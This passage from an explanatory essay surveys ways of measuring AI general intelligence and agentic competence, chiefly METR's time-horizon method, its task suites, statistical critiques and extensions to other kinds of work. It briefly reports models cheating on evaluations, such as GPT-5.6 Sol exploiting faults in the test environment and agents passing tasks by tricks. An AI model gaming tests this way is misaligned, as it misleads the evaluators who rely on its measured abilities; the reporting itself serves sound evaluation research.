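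Another reply, made in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), is that the choice of machine matters only for short sequences of data, and that its influence fades as data or background knowledge accumulates. This argument works well for a system that predicts what comes next but poorly for a scoring rule, because the weights an examiner gives to tasks stay the same however long the test lasts. Agents can also fail to collect the evidence that would correct them. Leike and Hutter describe an agent that starts out almost certain that any departure from a fixed routine will end in disaster. It keeps to the routine as long as it yields even a modest reward, so it never finds out that it was wrong.

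Their examples are extreme, and ordinary machines may well rank most pairs of agents the same way. But someone still has to choose the machine, and the definition was supposed to make such choices unnecessary.

Even if researchers agreed on a machine, they would still have to settle whether simple environments deserve more weight. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. This objection matters for agents that do practical work. Describing the faulty calendar, its users and the world's time zones would take a very long program, so on any ordinary machine, repairing the calendar would add almost nothing to an agent's score, while guessing coin tosses would add far more.

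### Efficiency at learning

François Chollet, another AI researcher, argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill is poor evidence of intelligence, because a system with enough training or built-in knowledge can be highly skilled at a task and still be unable to cope with new ones. He defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", allowing for the system's prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalising to the new tasks. Suppose two agents with the same prior knowledge learn to use an unfamiliar accounting program until each completes 80% of the jobs it is given. If one needed 10 practice jobs and the other 10,000, the first is more intelligent in Chollet's sense, although they are now equally skilled.

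This definition also leaves much to choice. Someone has to select the scope of tasks and the weights for averaging over them. Chollet recommends comparing general AI with human intelligence and starting from similar prior knowledge, which is reasonable but still a choice. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) restates his measure as the speed of learning divided by experience, knowledge and built-in structure, and notes that these terms can be quantified in different ways. Chollet's own formal version relies on algorithmic information theory, which measures information by program length, so it needs a reference machine too.

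*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, questions whether everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning. Agentic competence certainly involves more than that. The owner of the calendar wants it repaired, and the best agent for the job may be one that has practised on a million similar faults. Efficient learning becomes valuable when a task is unlike anything the agent has practised.

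### Ten domains at 10% each

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues chose to weight ten domains of ability equally. Each domain is worth 10% of the total, and a score of 100% means AGI, which they define as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The domains come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which abilities tend to go together in people's test results.

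| Domain (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

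These scores are now out of date. The website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models in August 2026, and a November paper, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), still took its figures from the 2025 table. Claims that AGI has arrived have not come with newer scores. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI both made such claims in September 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test, and compares the model with tests that researchers had already proposed.

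The weights did not come from the psychological theory. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* distinguishes the theory, which predates the dispute about AGI, from later decisions about how to adapt and weight the tests for AI. Hendrycks and colleagues also left out the theory's physical abilities. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory but gives half the weight to the average of four cognitive domains and half to a single sensory and motor domain, so a system with full marks in the cognitive domains and zero in the sensory and motor domain scores 50%.

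The weights within each domain also matter. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) lists planning as 10% of the reasoning domain, and so 1% of the total. Moving a pointer quickly, which one suggested test checks by asking the test-taker to draw circles with a mouse, also counts for 1%. An agent could lose all its ability to plan and its total would drop by only one percentage point, which makes the total a weak guide to agentic competence. Hendrycks and colleagues do not present the total as a direct predictor of automation.

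They also say that they chose their weights to reward breadth and that many other weightings are possible. They warn that a system with no long-term memory could still score 90%, and advise publishing the ten separate scores beside the total. Reynolds (2025) raises the same concern in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asking whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can be generally intelligent.

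### Two averages, two rankings

People who agree on the weights can still disagree about how to average. Suppose agent X scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 in three equally weighted fields, and agent Y scores 0.6 in each. The arithmetic mean, which adds the scores and divides by three, puts X ahead by 0.63 to 0.60. The geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the cube root, puts Y ahead by 0.60 to 0.43.

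Each average suits a different kind of work. If the scores are success rates and separate tasks arrive equally often from each field, X will complete about 63 in every 100 and Y will complete 60. But if each job has one stage from every field, and success at one stage does not affect the next, X will finish 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 8% of jobs, while Y will finish about 22%. The geometric mean ranks agents in the same order as this product. A manager who can send all the work in the third field to someone else would ignore both averages and choose X.

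The ranking also depends on the weights. Under the arithmetic mean, X stays ahead only if the third field has less than three-eighths of the total weight.

Fourati, like Chojecki in his index, prefers averages that penalize weak scores. He recalculates the scores of Hendrycks and colleagues with a range of averages. GPT-5 gets 58% under the arithmetic mean (one point above the published total) and 16% under the geometric mean. But its true geometric mean is zero, because it scored zero for long-term memory storage. Fourati gets 16% because he replaces zeros with one millionth of a full score. Replacing them with one thousandth would give about 31%.

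His preferred measure averages the results across the whole range of averages and gives GPT-5 a score of 24%. He supports it by noting that 24% is closer than 58% is to the model's scores of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of reasoning puzzles. This is weak support, because percentages from two unrelated tests can be close by coincidence.

Rankings of real models can reverse in the same way as those of X and Y. Fourati lists the results of four models from 2025 on 17 benchmarks. GPT-5.1 leads Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 58.2 to 56.5 on the arithmetic mean but trails it by 39.7 to 42.3 on the geometric mean. GPT-5.1 scores higher on 13 of the 17 benchmarks, but it scores only 3.5% on a test of understanding computer screens, where Claude scores 36.2%. Without that benchmark, GPT-5.1 leads on both means.

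### What can be ranked without weights

Under one ranking rule that needs no weights, an agent ranks above another if it is at least as good in every field and better in at least one. This rule cannot rank X against Y, but it would put an agent with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 above both.

GPT-5 ranks above GPT-4 by this rule, because it scores at least as high in all ten domains and higher in seven. Any set of positive weights would put it ahead, but the size of its lead depends on the weights. The lead is 30 percentage points with equal weights, and would be close to 70 if reasoning had nearly all the weight, or close to zero if speed did.

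In Fourati's list, Gemini 3 Pro beats Gemini 2.5 Pro on all 17 benchmarks, so it ranks higher. It also beats GPT-5.1 on 16, often by a wide margin, but on a set of software repairs it scores 76.2% to GPT-5.1's 76.3%, so the rule doesn't rank either model above the other. Most people would ignore a tenth of a percentage point, but that requires a judgement about weights, namely that a small loss on one benchmark matters less than large gains on the others.

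The rule's rankings also depend on which fields are in the list. Leike and Hutter proved that the rule ranks no agent above another when the list includes every environment a computer could generate. For any agent that does worse than a rival in one environment, they can construct another that rewards the agent for acting exactly as it does and punishes the rival for acting differently. The rule is useful only with a limited list of fields, and it can usually rank more pairs of agents when the list is shorter. The calendar's owner can limit her list to the kinds of task needed to repair the calendar.

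## Human working time as the unit of difficulty

An average of test scores has no natural unit, so it is hard to say what more an AI system can do when its average rises from 27% to 57%. In 2023 the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested describing AI systems by a length of time instead. He called a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts at most mental tasks when each expert has time t for the task. A one-minute AGI would have to answer questions better than most experts can in a minute, and a one-month AGI would have to do better than most experts on projects that take a month.

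Testing this directly would require a fair sample of all mental tasks and a large number of experts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, 2025) cites Ngo's proposal and turns a related idea into a measurement, mainly for software tasks. It uses human working time only to measure how hard each task is, not to have agents compete with experts. The paper defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured in human working time, at which the agent succeeds half the time.

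METR chose task length because agents often have the skills and knowledge for each step but struggle to string many steps together, according to its shorter announcement, also called *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Sinha and colleagues found the same thing in their running-total experiment, which used a much simpler task.

### From working hours to a time horizon

The first version of the measurement used 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single steps that take a person one to 30 seconds. Another 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks that take a minute to about 30 hours. The other seven came from RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning research problems, each meant to take an expert about eight hours.

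METR then took its human baselines for the HCAST tasks from attempts by skilled professionals, who worked in the same computer environment as the agents and earned bonuses for success and speed. METR's own staff timed the single steps. Altogether, people made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours.

A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts. Suppose two contractors repair the faulty calendar, one in 30 minutes and the other in two hours. The geometric mean is the square root of 30 × 120, or 60 minutes, whereas the ordinary average is 75 minutes. The geometric mean suits a scale on which every doubling counts as one step, because a time twice as long as the typical one and a time half as long cancel out. METR's researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks themselves because they had no suitable times from successful attempts. They assigned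 every RE-Bench task a length of eight hours and set the pass mark at the average score people reached in roughly that time.

Each agent attempted each task about eight times. Most agents used the same simple harness, which let them run Python programs and system commands. Each run counted as a pass or a fail, so an agent that did most of a task got no credit. Kwa and colleagues also gave less weight to tasks that resemble one another, such as crosswords of different sizes. Sixteen similar tasks together counted four times as much as a single unusual one.

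The last step is to fit a curve to each agent's results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h / t)))

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and h and β describe the agent. The slope β sets how steeply p falls each time t doubles. A computer finds the h and β that make the agent's actual passes and failures most likely. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon.

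For an agent with a 60-minute horizon and a slope of 0.6 per doubling, a 15-minute task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the exponent is −1.2 and the predicted success rate is 1 / (1 + 0.30), or 77%. A four-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, and the predicted success rate is 23%. The table applies the same curve to five of METR's tasks.

| Task | Human time | Predicted success |
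|---|---|---|
| Pick out the shell script (a file of system commands) from four file names | 3 seconds | 99.8% |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute | 97% |
| Find and fix a fault in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes | 84% |
| Write a program that converts data between formats, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes | 51% |
| Make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster on graphics chips | 8 hours | 14% |

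The success rates of real agents fit curves of this kind fairly well, but they dropped abruptly at tasks that take humans about one minute, where the single-step tasks end and the HCAST tasks begin.

METR fixes the difficulty of most tasks in advance, from how long they take humans, so the horizon is tied to a measure that doesn't depend on the agents' scores. Exam designers, by contrast, usually learn which questions are hard from the candidates' answers. If METR added 100 very hard tasks, an agent would solve a smaller percentage of the tasks, but its horizon would in principle stay the same.

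In the March 2025 results, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest horizon, at 59 minutes. GPT-3, from 2020, failed every task longer than a minute. Across 13 models released since 2019, the horizon doubled about every 212 days, or seven months. Kwa and colleagues recalculated this figure 10,000 times on random resamples of their tasks and runs, and 95% of the results fell between 171 and 249 days.

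They also read samples of failed runs to see what had changed. Of 31 failures by a 2023 version of GPT-4, 12 came from repeating an action that had already failed, compared with two of 32 for OpenAI's later model o1. So part of the gain in horizon came from better recovery from mistakes. This skill is central to agentic competence, and a test of knowledge would miss it.

### What a two-hour horizon means

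METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it posts its measurements, clarifies that a two-hour time horizon refers to how long the tasks take a human, not how long the agent can work. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a whole program in one go.

The horizon also doesn't cover every job that takes a person two hours. METR draws its tasks mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and expects horizons in other kinds of work to differ enormously. The tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike much paid work. METR also measures a task's length by how long it takes someone new to the project, like a freelancer or a recent hire. The calendar program's regular maintainer might need only 20 minutes for a repair that takes a contractor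 two hours, but METR would count it as a two-hour task.

A horizon also doesn't measure how consistent an agent is from one run to the next. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes in the original measurements. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

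The length of a task is also different from the total amount of work. Solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could share the work. METR assigns long times only to work that is hard to divide this way, such as debugging a complicated system in which each repair exposes a new fault that can be understood only by knowing the earlier ones.

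### A larger suite and a faster trend

In January 2026 METR replaced its task suite with a version containing 228 tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The removals and revisions were mainly because task descriptions were confusing, scoring was faulty, or agents could easily pass the tasks by a trick.

The number of tasks that take humans eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which narrowed the uncertainty for the best agents. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the range fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times. But only five of the 31 long tasks had measured human times, compared with six of the original 14, so most of the human times for long tasks were estimates.

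METR ran 14 models on the new suite, and some of the horizons moved a long way.

| Model | Original horizon (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

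None of these models had changed in the meantime. The later GPT-4's horizon was more than 50% longer than the earlier one's on the original suite, but the two horizons were practically equal on the new suite.

The trend became steeper because the estimated horizons of older models fell and those of newer models rose. For models released since 2023, the doubling time dropped from 165 days to 131, which raises yearly growth in horizons from about 4.6-fold to about 6.9-fold. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty from the old ones, and acknowledges that it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

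METR also switched to Inspect, testing software from the UK AI Security Institute, and changed the harness in the process. On the original tasks, the switch raised the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 122 to 164 minutes and lowered o3's from 94 to 78. METR attributes most of the overall change to the tasks and to random variation between runs. *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, an April 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argued that METR was underrating agents by not testing them in commercial harnesses such as Claude Code. The critics withdrew part of this complaint after learning that METR had tried Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex and found no significant difference.

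### Close to the ceiling

The new suite was nearly too easy within weeks. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally.

The interval is so wide because of a ceiling effect. Tasks reveal most about an agent's horizon when it passes them about half the time. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* points out that Opus 4.6 passed 94% of the tasks lasting between 16 minutes and about an hour. Its 98% success rate on the 82 tasks under four minutes therefore added almost no information. Only the few longest of the suite's 228 tasks could show the limit of the agent's ability, and none was over 30 hours.

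METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows that when an agent is near the ceiling of a task suite, better performance can lower its estimated time horizon. If Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimate would have been nine hours instead of 12. The real agent failed a few very easy tasks, which would be almost impossible under a steep curve, so the fitted curve slopes more gently and reaches 50% at a longer task length. In a suite with many tasks too hard for the agent, failures on the long tasks would prevent this shift.

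A mistake in METR's analysis had a similar effect. Until March 2026, its fitting procedure included a penalty on steep slopes, which made the curves slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Other reasonable choices of curve give horizons for Opus 4.6 that differ by a factor of about 1.5. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) lets difficulty rise unevenly with human time and gets estimates that fit the data better.

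A few tasks can affect a model's measured horizon more than the shape of the curve does. METR has published about 15% of its tasks and keeps the rest private so that developers do not train models on them. Without the published tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference comes from the five RE-Bench tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised those five. METR attributes the difference to the small number of long tasks, which means that an agent that happens to be good at one type can gain several hours.

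The human times are uncertain too. METR calculates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of its researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. A task estimated at 16 hours could therefore easily be a six-hour task. The tasks with the longest listed times are more likely to have been overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the best agents. A rough correction lowers Opus 4.6's horizon to about seven and a half hours, although METR warns against relying on that number.

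In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current task suite. In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating, such as exploiting faults in the test environment, than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored the runs that involved cheating.

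The growth rate is more dependable than any single horizon. If all the human times were twice as long as they should be, every horizon would also be twice as long, but the doubling time would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertain human times and failed human attempts. Counting the failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, because the original method times only the people who succeed. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. But these variations reuse METR's tasks, and the trend is more sensitive to the choice of tasks, since the change of suite in January moved the doubling time by about 20%.

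### The cost of longer tasks

The LessWrong post argued that the remedy was easy and that METR should add more long tasks, since it had the money. A METR researcher replied that METR was working on this, but that money was only part of the difficulty. Another reply estimated that the incomplete human baselines for HCAST and RE-Bench had taken several researcher-years.

Timing people on longer tasks takes many hours of skilled work. About half of the attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. At that rate, three successful attempts at a 40-hour task would require about six people and up to 240 hours. Thirty such tasks would take up to 7,200 hours, nearly three times the total for the original study. Each task also has to be new, free of loopholes and possible to score automatically. Longer tasks are also less likely to be self-contained, since most projects that last for weeks involve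 other people.

A suite can also become too easy before it is finished. METR worked with Epoch AI, a research organisation, on MirrorCode, in which agents rebuild existing programs. Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line set of biology tools, which Epoch thought would take an engineer weeks. The METR researcher said that agents seemed to have solved part of MirrorCode while its makers were still developing it. The researcher also said that its tasks were less representative than those in the existing suite.

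Cheaper ways to judge difficulty include training AI models to estimate how long a task would take a person and using records of ordinary work. But according to the reply that described the cost of baselines, many of the new measures will probably no longer use human hours as their unit. The reply suggested that METR might soon be able to tell whether AI makes researchers ten times faster, but not whether an agent's horizon exceeds 200 hours.

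For now, METR still measures difficulty in human working time, but it has extended the scale. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published its latest results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that measuring them is becoming more difficult. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new suite adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. The exponential trend continued, although agents did worse on work that calls for judgement.

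The best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites the news site The Information for this figure and for a doubling time in task length of about 3.6 months. At that rate, task length grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the seven-month doubling time from 2025.

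Forecasts based on the slower trend have quickly become outdated. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By November the longest horizon was roughly 40 hours. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extended their trend and predicted that agents would reach a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. A 40-hour horizon that doubled every 3.6 months would reach that length in seven or eight months. To measure it properly, METR would need tasks that take people several months.

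## Whether human time tracks what is hard for machines

METR's time horizon expresses an agent's ability in hours of human work. This makes sense only if each task takes people a reasonably definite amount of time, and if tasks that take people longer are harder for both people and machines. For the horizon to describe agents in general, this must also be true of work other than software. The evidence for these assumptions is uneven, and some of it appeared only in the autumn of 2026.

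### Whose working time?

METR checked how much task times depend on who does the work, using five issues that its own staff had needed to resolve in one of its software projects. Hired contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the project. The contractors were slower because they lacked context, not because they were weak programmers. METR's contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. But a maintainer remembers earlier faults, knows where in the program to look, and knows whether colleagues would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair.

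METR also gave the five issues to three models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The models did worse than the maintainers' times would predict, but about as well as the contractors' times would. This is a reason for using contractors' times, since an agent, like a contractor, starts without knowing the project. However, five issues are a small sample.

Rein argued in the AXRP interview that timing random people would be of little use because they would not be doing these tasks in real life. METR looks for people with roughly the expertise of those who would.

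These people's times are often uncertain too. Each task typically had about four human attempts, according to Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley. METR had no usable human times for 29% of the 228 tasks in its January 2026 suite and relied on an expert's figure instead. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reused METR's data but kept only the 96 tasks from HCAST and RE-Bench whose lengths came from human attempts.

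ErnestScribbler, whose reanalysis found that METR's doubling time was stable, also calculated how much errors in the human times could change the horizons themselves. Including the uncertainty in the times makes the range around each horizon only 14% wider, because METR will have overestimated the times for some tasks and underestimated others, so random errors partly cancel out. But if all the times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as individual people typically differ from one another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. A model with a published horizon of one hour might then have a true horizon of 26 minutes or two hours and 18 minutes.

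That would not change the doubling time, but an error that grew with the length of the task would. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have introduced such an error by having stronger people attempt the harder tasks, and the published data cannot rule this out. Suppose the people who attempted the tasks listed at eight hours were twice as fast as those who attempted the one-hour tasks. The slower group would have needed 16 hours for the eight-hour tasks. An agent whose measured horizon rose from one hour to eight over a year would appear to have doubled its horizon three times, or once every four months, when it had really doubled it four times, or once every three months. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

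### Long tasks and hard tasks

Two tasks can take the same time even if far fewer people can do one of them. Filan, the host of AXRP, gave the example of multiplying 67 by 34 by hand, which many people can do in a couple of minutes. Fewer people can solve a separable differential equation, a standard exercise in university calculus, but those who can may take about as long. METR's method would give the two tasks the same length, because it counts only the times of people who succeed. Filan worried that this compresses the range of difficulty.

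Rein replied that METR leaves expertise out on purpose. Researchers usually show that one AI system is smarter than another by giving it problems that fewer people can solve. Rein had worked on one such test, GPQA, made up of roughly PhD-level science questions, and models could already answer most of them. But their scores on such tests could not explain why the same models failed at simple errands. Rein suggested that if expertise is factored out, what remains may be closer to the number of actions a task requires, and so to "agency more broadly". He also called the number of actions a "mushy" idea and the matter an open question.

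His reply is good if the aim is to measure agentic competence, the ability to carry a task through many steps. But with it he gives up the claim that human time measures how hard a task is for people in the usual sense. The scale that Romero and colleagues anchored to the world population would put the differential equation well above the multiplication, because far fewer people can solve it. METR's scale puts them at a similar level because they take a similar amount of work for someone who knows how to do both.

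METR's tasks do not completely separate work from expertise. One of them uses a modified version of MD5, an old algorithm that turns any file into a short string of characters. The agent has to find two files that produce the same string, which requires knowing the published attacks on MD5 and working out how to adapt one. Rein thought the task demanded expertise more than long sequences of actions, and he thought METR had only estimated its length.

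Ignoring failed attempts also hides some of the difficulty. If two tasks each take successful people an hour, but everyone completes one and only half complete the other, METR gives both a length of one hour. Rein would like to count the failures, but he thinks this would require more attempts per task. He mentioned survival analysis, a method from medical statistics that can treat three hours of work without success as evidence that the person needed more than three hours.

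METR left the failures out because many people failed for reasons that do not apply to models, as it explains in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), a comparison of AI progress in several kinds of work. Some contractors, for example, gave up on tasks that seemed within their ability. In that comparison, METR did correct for failures on OSWorld, a set of tasks that involve using a computer through its screen. People had succeeded at 72% of these tasks, so METR divided the human times by 0.72, which increased them by 38%. ErnestScribbler's correction for failed attempts had an effect of similar size on METR's main results.

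### When longer is no harder

The strongest evidence that human time tracks difficulty for machines comes from METR's original suite. METR found a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithm of a task's human time and the models' average success rate. The correlation between one model's results and another's was typically lower, at 0.73. This comparison somewhat favors human time, because an average over many models is less noisy than a single model's results. The tasks also ranged from about a second to 30 hours, and over such a wide range even a crude measure of difficulty should correlate fairly well with success.

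The relationship is much weaker for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. In fitting its curve, METR assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for agents by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption in their October 2026 study. They used the results of 26 AI models on the 228 tasks to estimate how hard each task was for machines, and fitted a curve relating this difficulty to human time. The curve could bend but not go down. It was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere.

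A 25-minute task in METR's suite is, on average, hardly more difficult for an agent than a 3-minute task. So an agent whose time horizon rises from 3 minutes to 30 has improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold.

To check that the bend was not an accident of the data, Nguyen and Fithian sorted the tasks into five groups, keeping similar tasks together. They fitted their curve to four groups and used it to predict the results in the fifth, repeating this for each group. On all 12 of their accuracy measures, the curve predicted better than a straight-line version that METR had tried. Most of the improvement came from GPT-4-generation models, which have horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For some of these models, the new horizon fell outside METR's original 95% interval. For the strongest models, the choice of curve made almost no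 difference.

METR's graph of progress still holds up surprisingly well. Nguyen and Fithian's method also gives each model an ability score, which has no natural unit, so they rescaled the scores to compare them with METR's horizons. The rescaled scores were almost identical to METR's horizons, and closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons were. METR may therefore have measured ability well but converted it badly into minutes. A model with a published horizon of ten minutes is probably in the right place relative to other models, but "ten minutes" may be a poor description of the tasks it can do half the time.

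The curve also depends on how many tasks there are at each length. *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 LessWrong post, points out that METR's original suite had only 14 tasks lasting between one and four hours, the range in which the best models made their progress that year. Nguyen and Fithian had no data for tasks longer than about 30 hours. They see no reason to assume the line stays straight there, and warn that it could be unusually flat or steep. METR's newest suite extends into this range, so the meaning of a 40-hour horizon depends on a part of the curve that their study could not check.

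### What else makes a task hard for an agent

Tasks that take humans the same time can differ greatly in difficulty for the same agent. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if success depended only on human time and the agent's ability, and each run were independent, an agent's runs at a task would all succeed or all fail in about 60% of cases. The actual figure was 83%.

Different agents also tend to have trouble with the same tasks. METR compared each model's performance on each task with what the task's length would predict, and found that the differences had an average correlation of 0.40 between models. The tasks must therefore have some property that affects agents in general and that human time does not capture.

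METR's own suggestion was "messiness". Its researchers listed 16 features that make real work harder than a typical test, such as a novel situation, a limited resource or the need to coordinate with others in real time. They gave each of the longer tasks one point per feature. Repairing a calendar, for instance, would earn points if the agent had only a few attempts and users kept changing the calendar while it worked. The average task scored 3.2 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

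Each extra point of messiness lowered success by roughly 8% compared with what the task's length would predict. Messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation that length left unexplained. If messy tasks took everyone longer, their human times would already reflect this, so the result suggests that messiness is a bigger problem for agents than for people. But messiness did not slow agents' progress, since their success on tasks under an hour rose by 40 percentage points from the start of 2023 in both the messier and the cleaner half of the suite.

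A later attempt to identify which task properties matter found almost nothing. In 2026 an analyst working with METR's task data had GPT-5.4 grade each task, from inside the task's environment, on about 25 properties. These included whether the task resembled the models' training, whether an agent could easily check its own score, and whether the solution required new ideas. The analyst then compared the grades with how much better or worse four recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6, had done than their time horizons predicted.

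The three properties that the analyst had named in advance as the most promising had small effects, one of them in the wrong direction. In the wider list, only one property had a significant effect in the expected direction, and it was barely significant, on only one of three statistical measures. Agents did slightly better than expected on tasks they could solve by combining approaches they already knew.

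This is weak evidence that the properties don't matter. METR's suite contains a narrow range of tasks, some of the definitions were vague, and GPT-5.4 may have graded tasks badly. Runs in which a model cheated counted as failures even if it could have solved the task honestly, which may have hidden real effects. The analyst still believed that agents are much better at some kinds of task than others, but became more doubtful that a few simple, objective properties could describe the pattern. No short list of properties can yet be used to adjust human time into a good measure of difficulty for machines.

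### Other kinds of work

In July 2025, METR extended its method to nine existing benchmarks, including its own suite. For most of them, it used results that others had published. It fitted the same kind of curve to each benchmark where it could, allowing for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions.

| Kind of work | Time horizon of the best models in 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics contests and programming | About 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubling every two to six months |
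| Using a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar rate, about two years behind |
| Tesla's self-driving | Calculated by a different method | Doubling about every 20 months |
| Questions about videos | None that METR considered meaningful | Not measured |

The horizons are now old, but the size of the gaps still matters. An agent of that period would have been about as likely to fail at filling in a web form that takes a person two minutes as at a programming task that takes two hours. Part of the gap may have come from inaccurate mouse clicks, which OSWorld found caused 75% of the failures it examined. But agents also had short horizons on WebArena, a set of web tasks where the agent can read the page's code, so inaccurate clicks may not be the whole explanation.

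The comparison doesn't establish that human time works as an anchor everywhere, with only the length of the horizon changing. For some benchmarks, METR had only a published overall score, which can't show whether agents did worse on longer tasks, so it assumed that success fell with human time as steeply as it did on its own suite. METR lists both computer-use benchmarks among those where researchers still need to test the link between human time and success using results for individual tasks.

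In a comment on the AI news site Transformer, a critic of METR's graph objected that annotators had guessed many of the human times and that AI companies train their models heavily for all of these benchmarks. If so, the benchmarks may not be independent, and similar trends across them could partly reflect shared errors.

The link between human time and model success varied across the benchmarks where METR could test it. Human time strongly predicted success in competitive programming. On the science questions in GPQA, the link weakened as models approached full marks. For questions about videos, the video's length had little effect. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. At that rate, its score would fall to 50% only for videos longer than about 1,000 minutes.

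A person can skip to the relevant part of a video, so human working time can be shorter than the video. METR therefore tried another set of videos, for which annotators had recorded the total length of the relevant parts. GPT-4o-mini's success on 3,000 questions had little or no relationship with that length either. METR suspects that a longer video doesn't add steps to the task, since the question often stays just as simple. On a benchmark of real freelance programming jobs, o1's success also had no significant relationship with how much a job paid.

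The largest later test covers office work and other jobs that people do at least partly in writing. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) used the US Department of Labor's descriptions of what workers do to collect about 12,000 examples covering more than 6,000 tasks. They had 41 language models produce responses. People with experience of each job judged whether a manager would accept the work without edits and reported how long the task would take a person.

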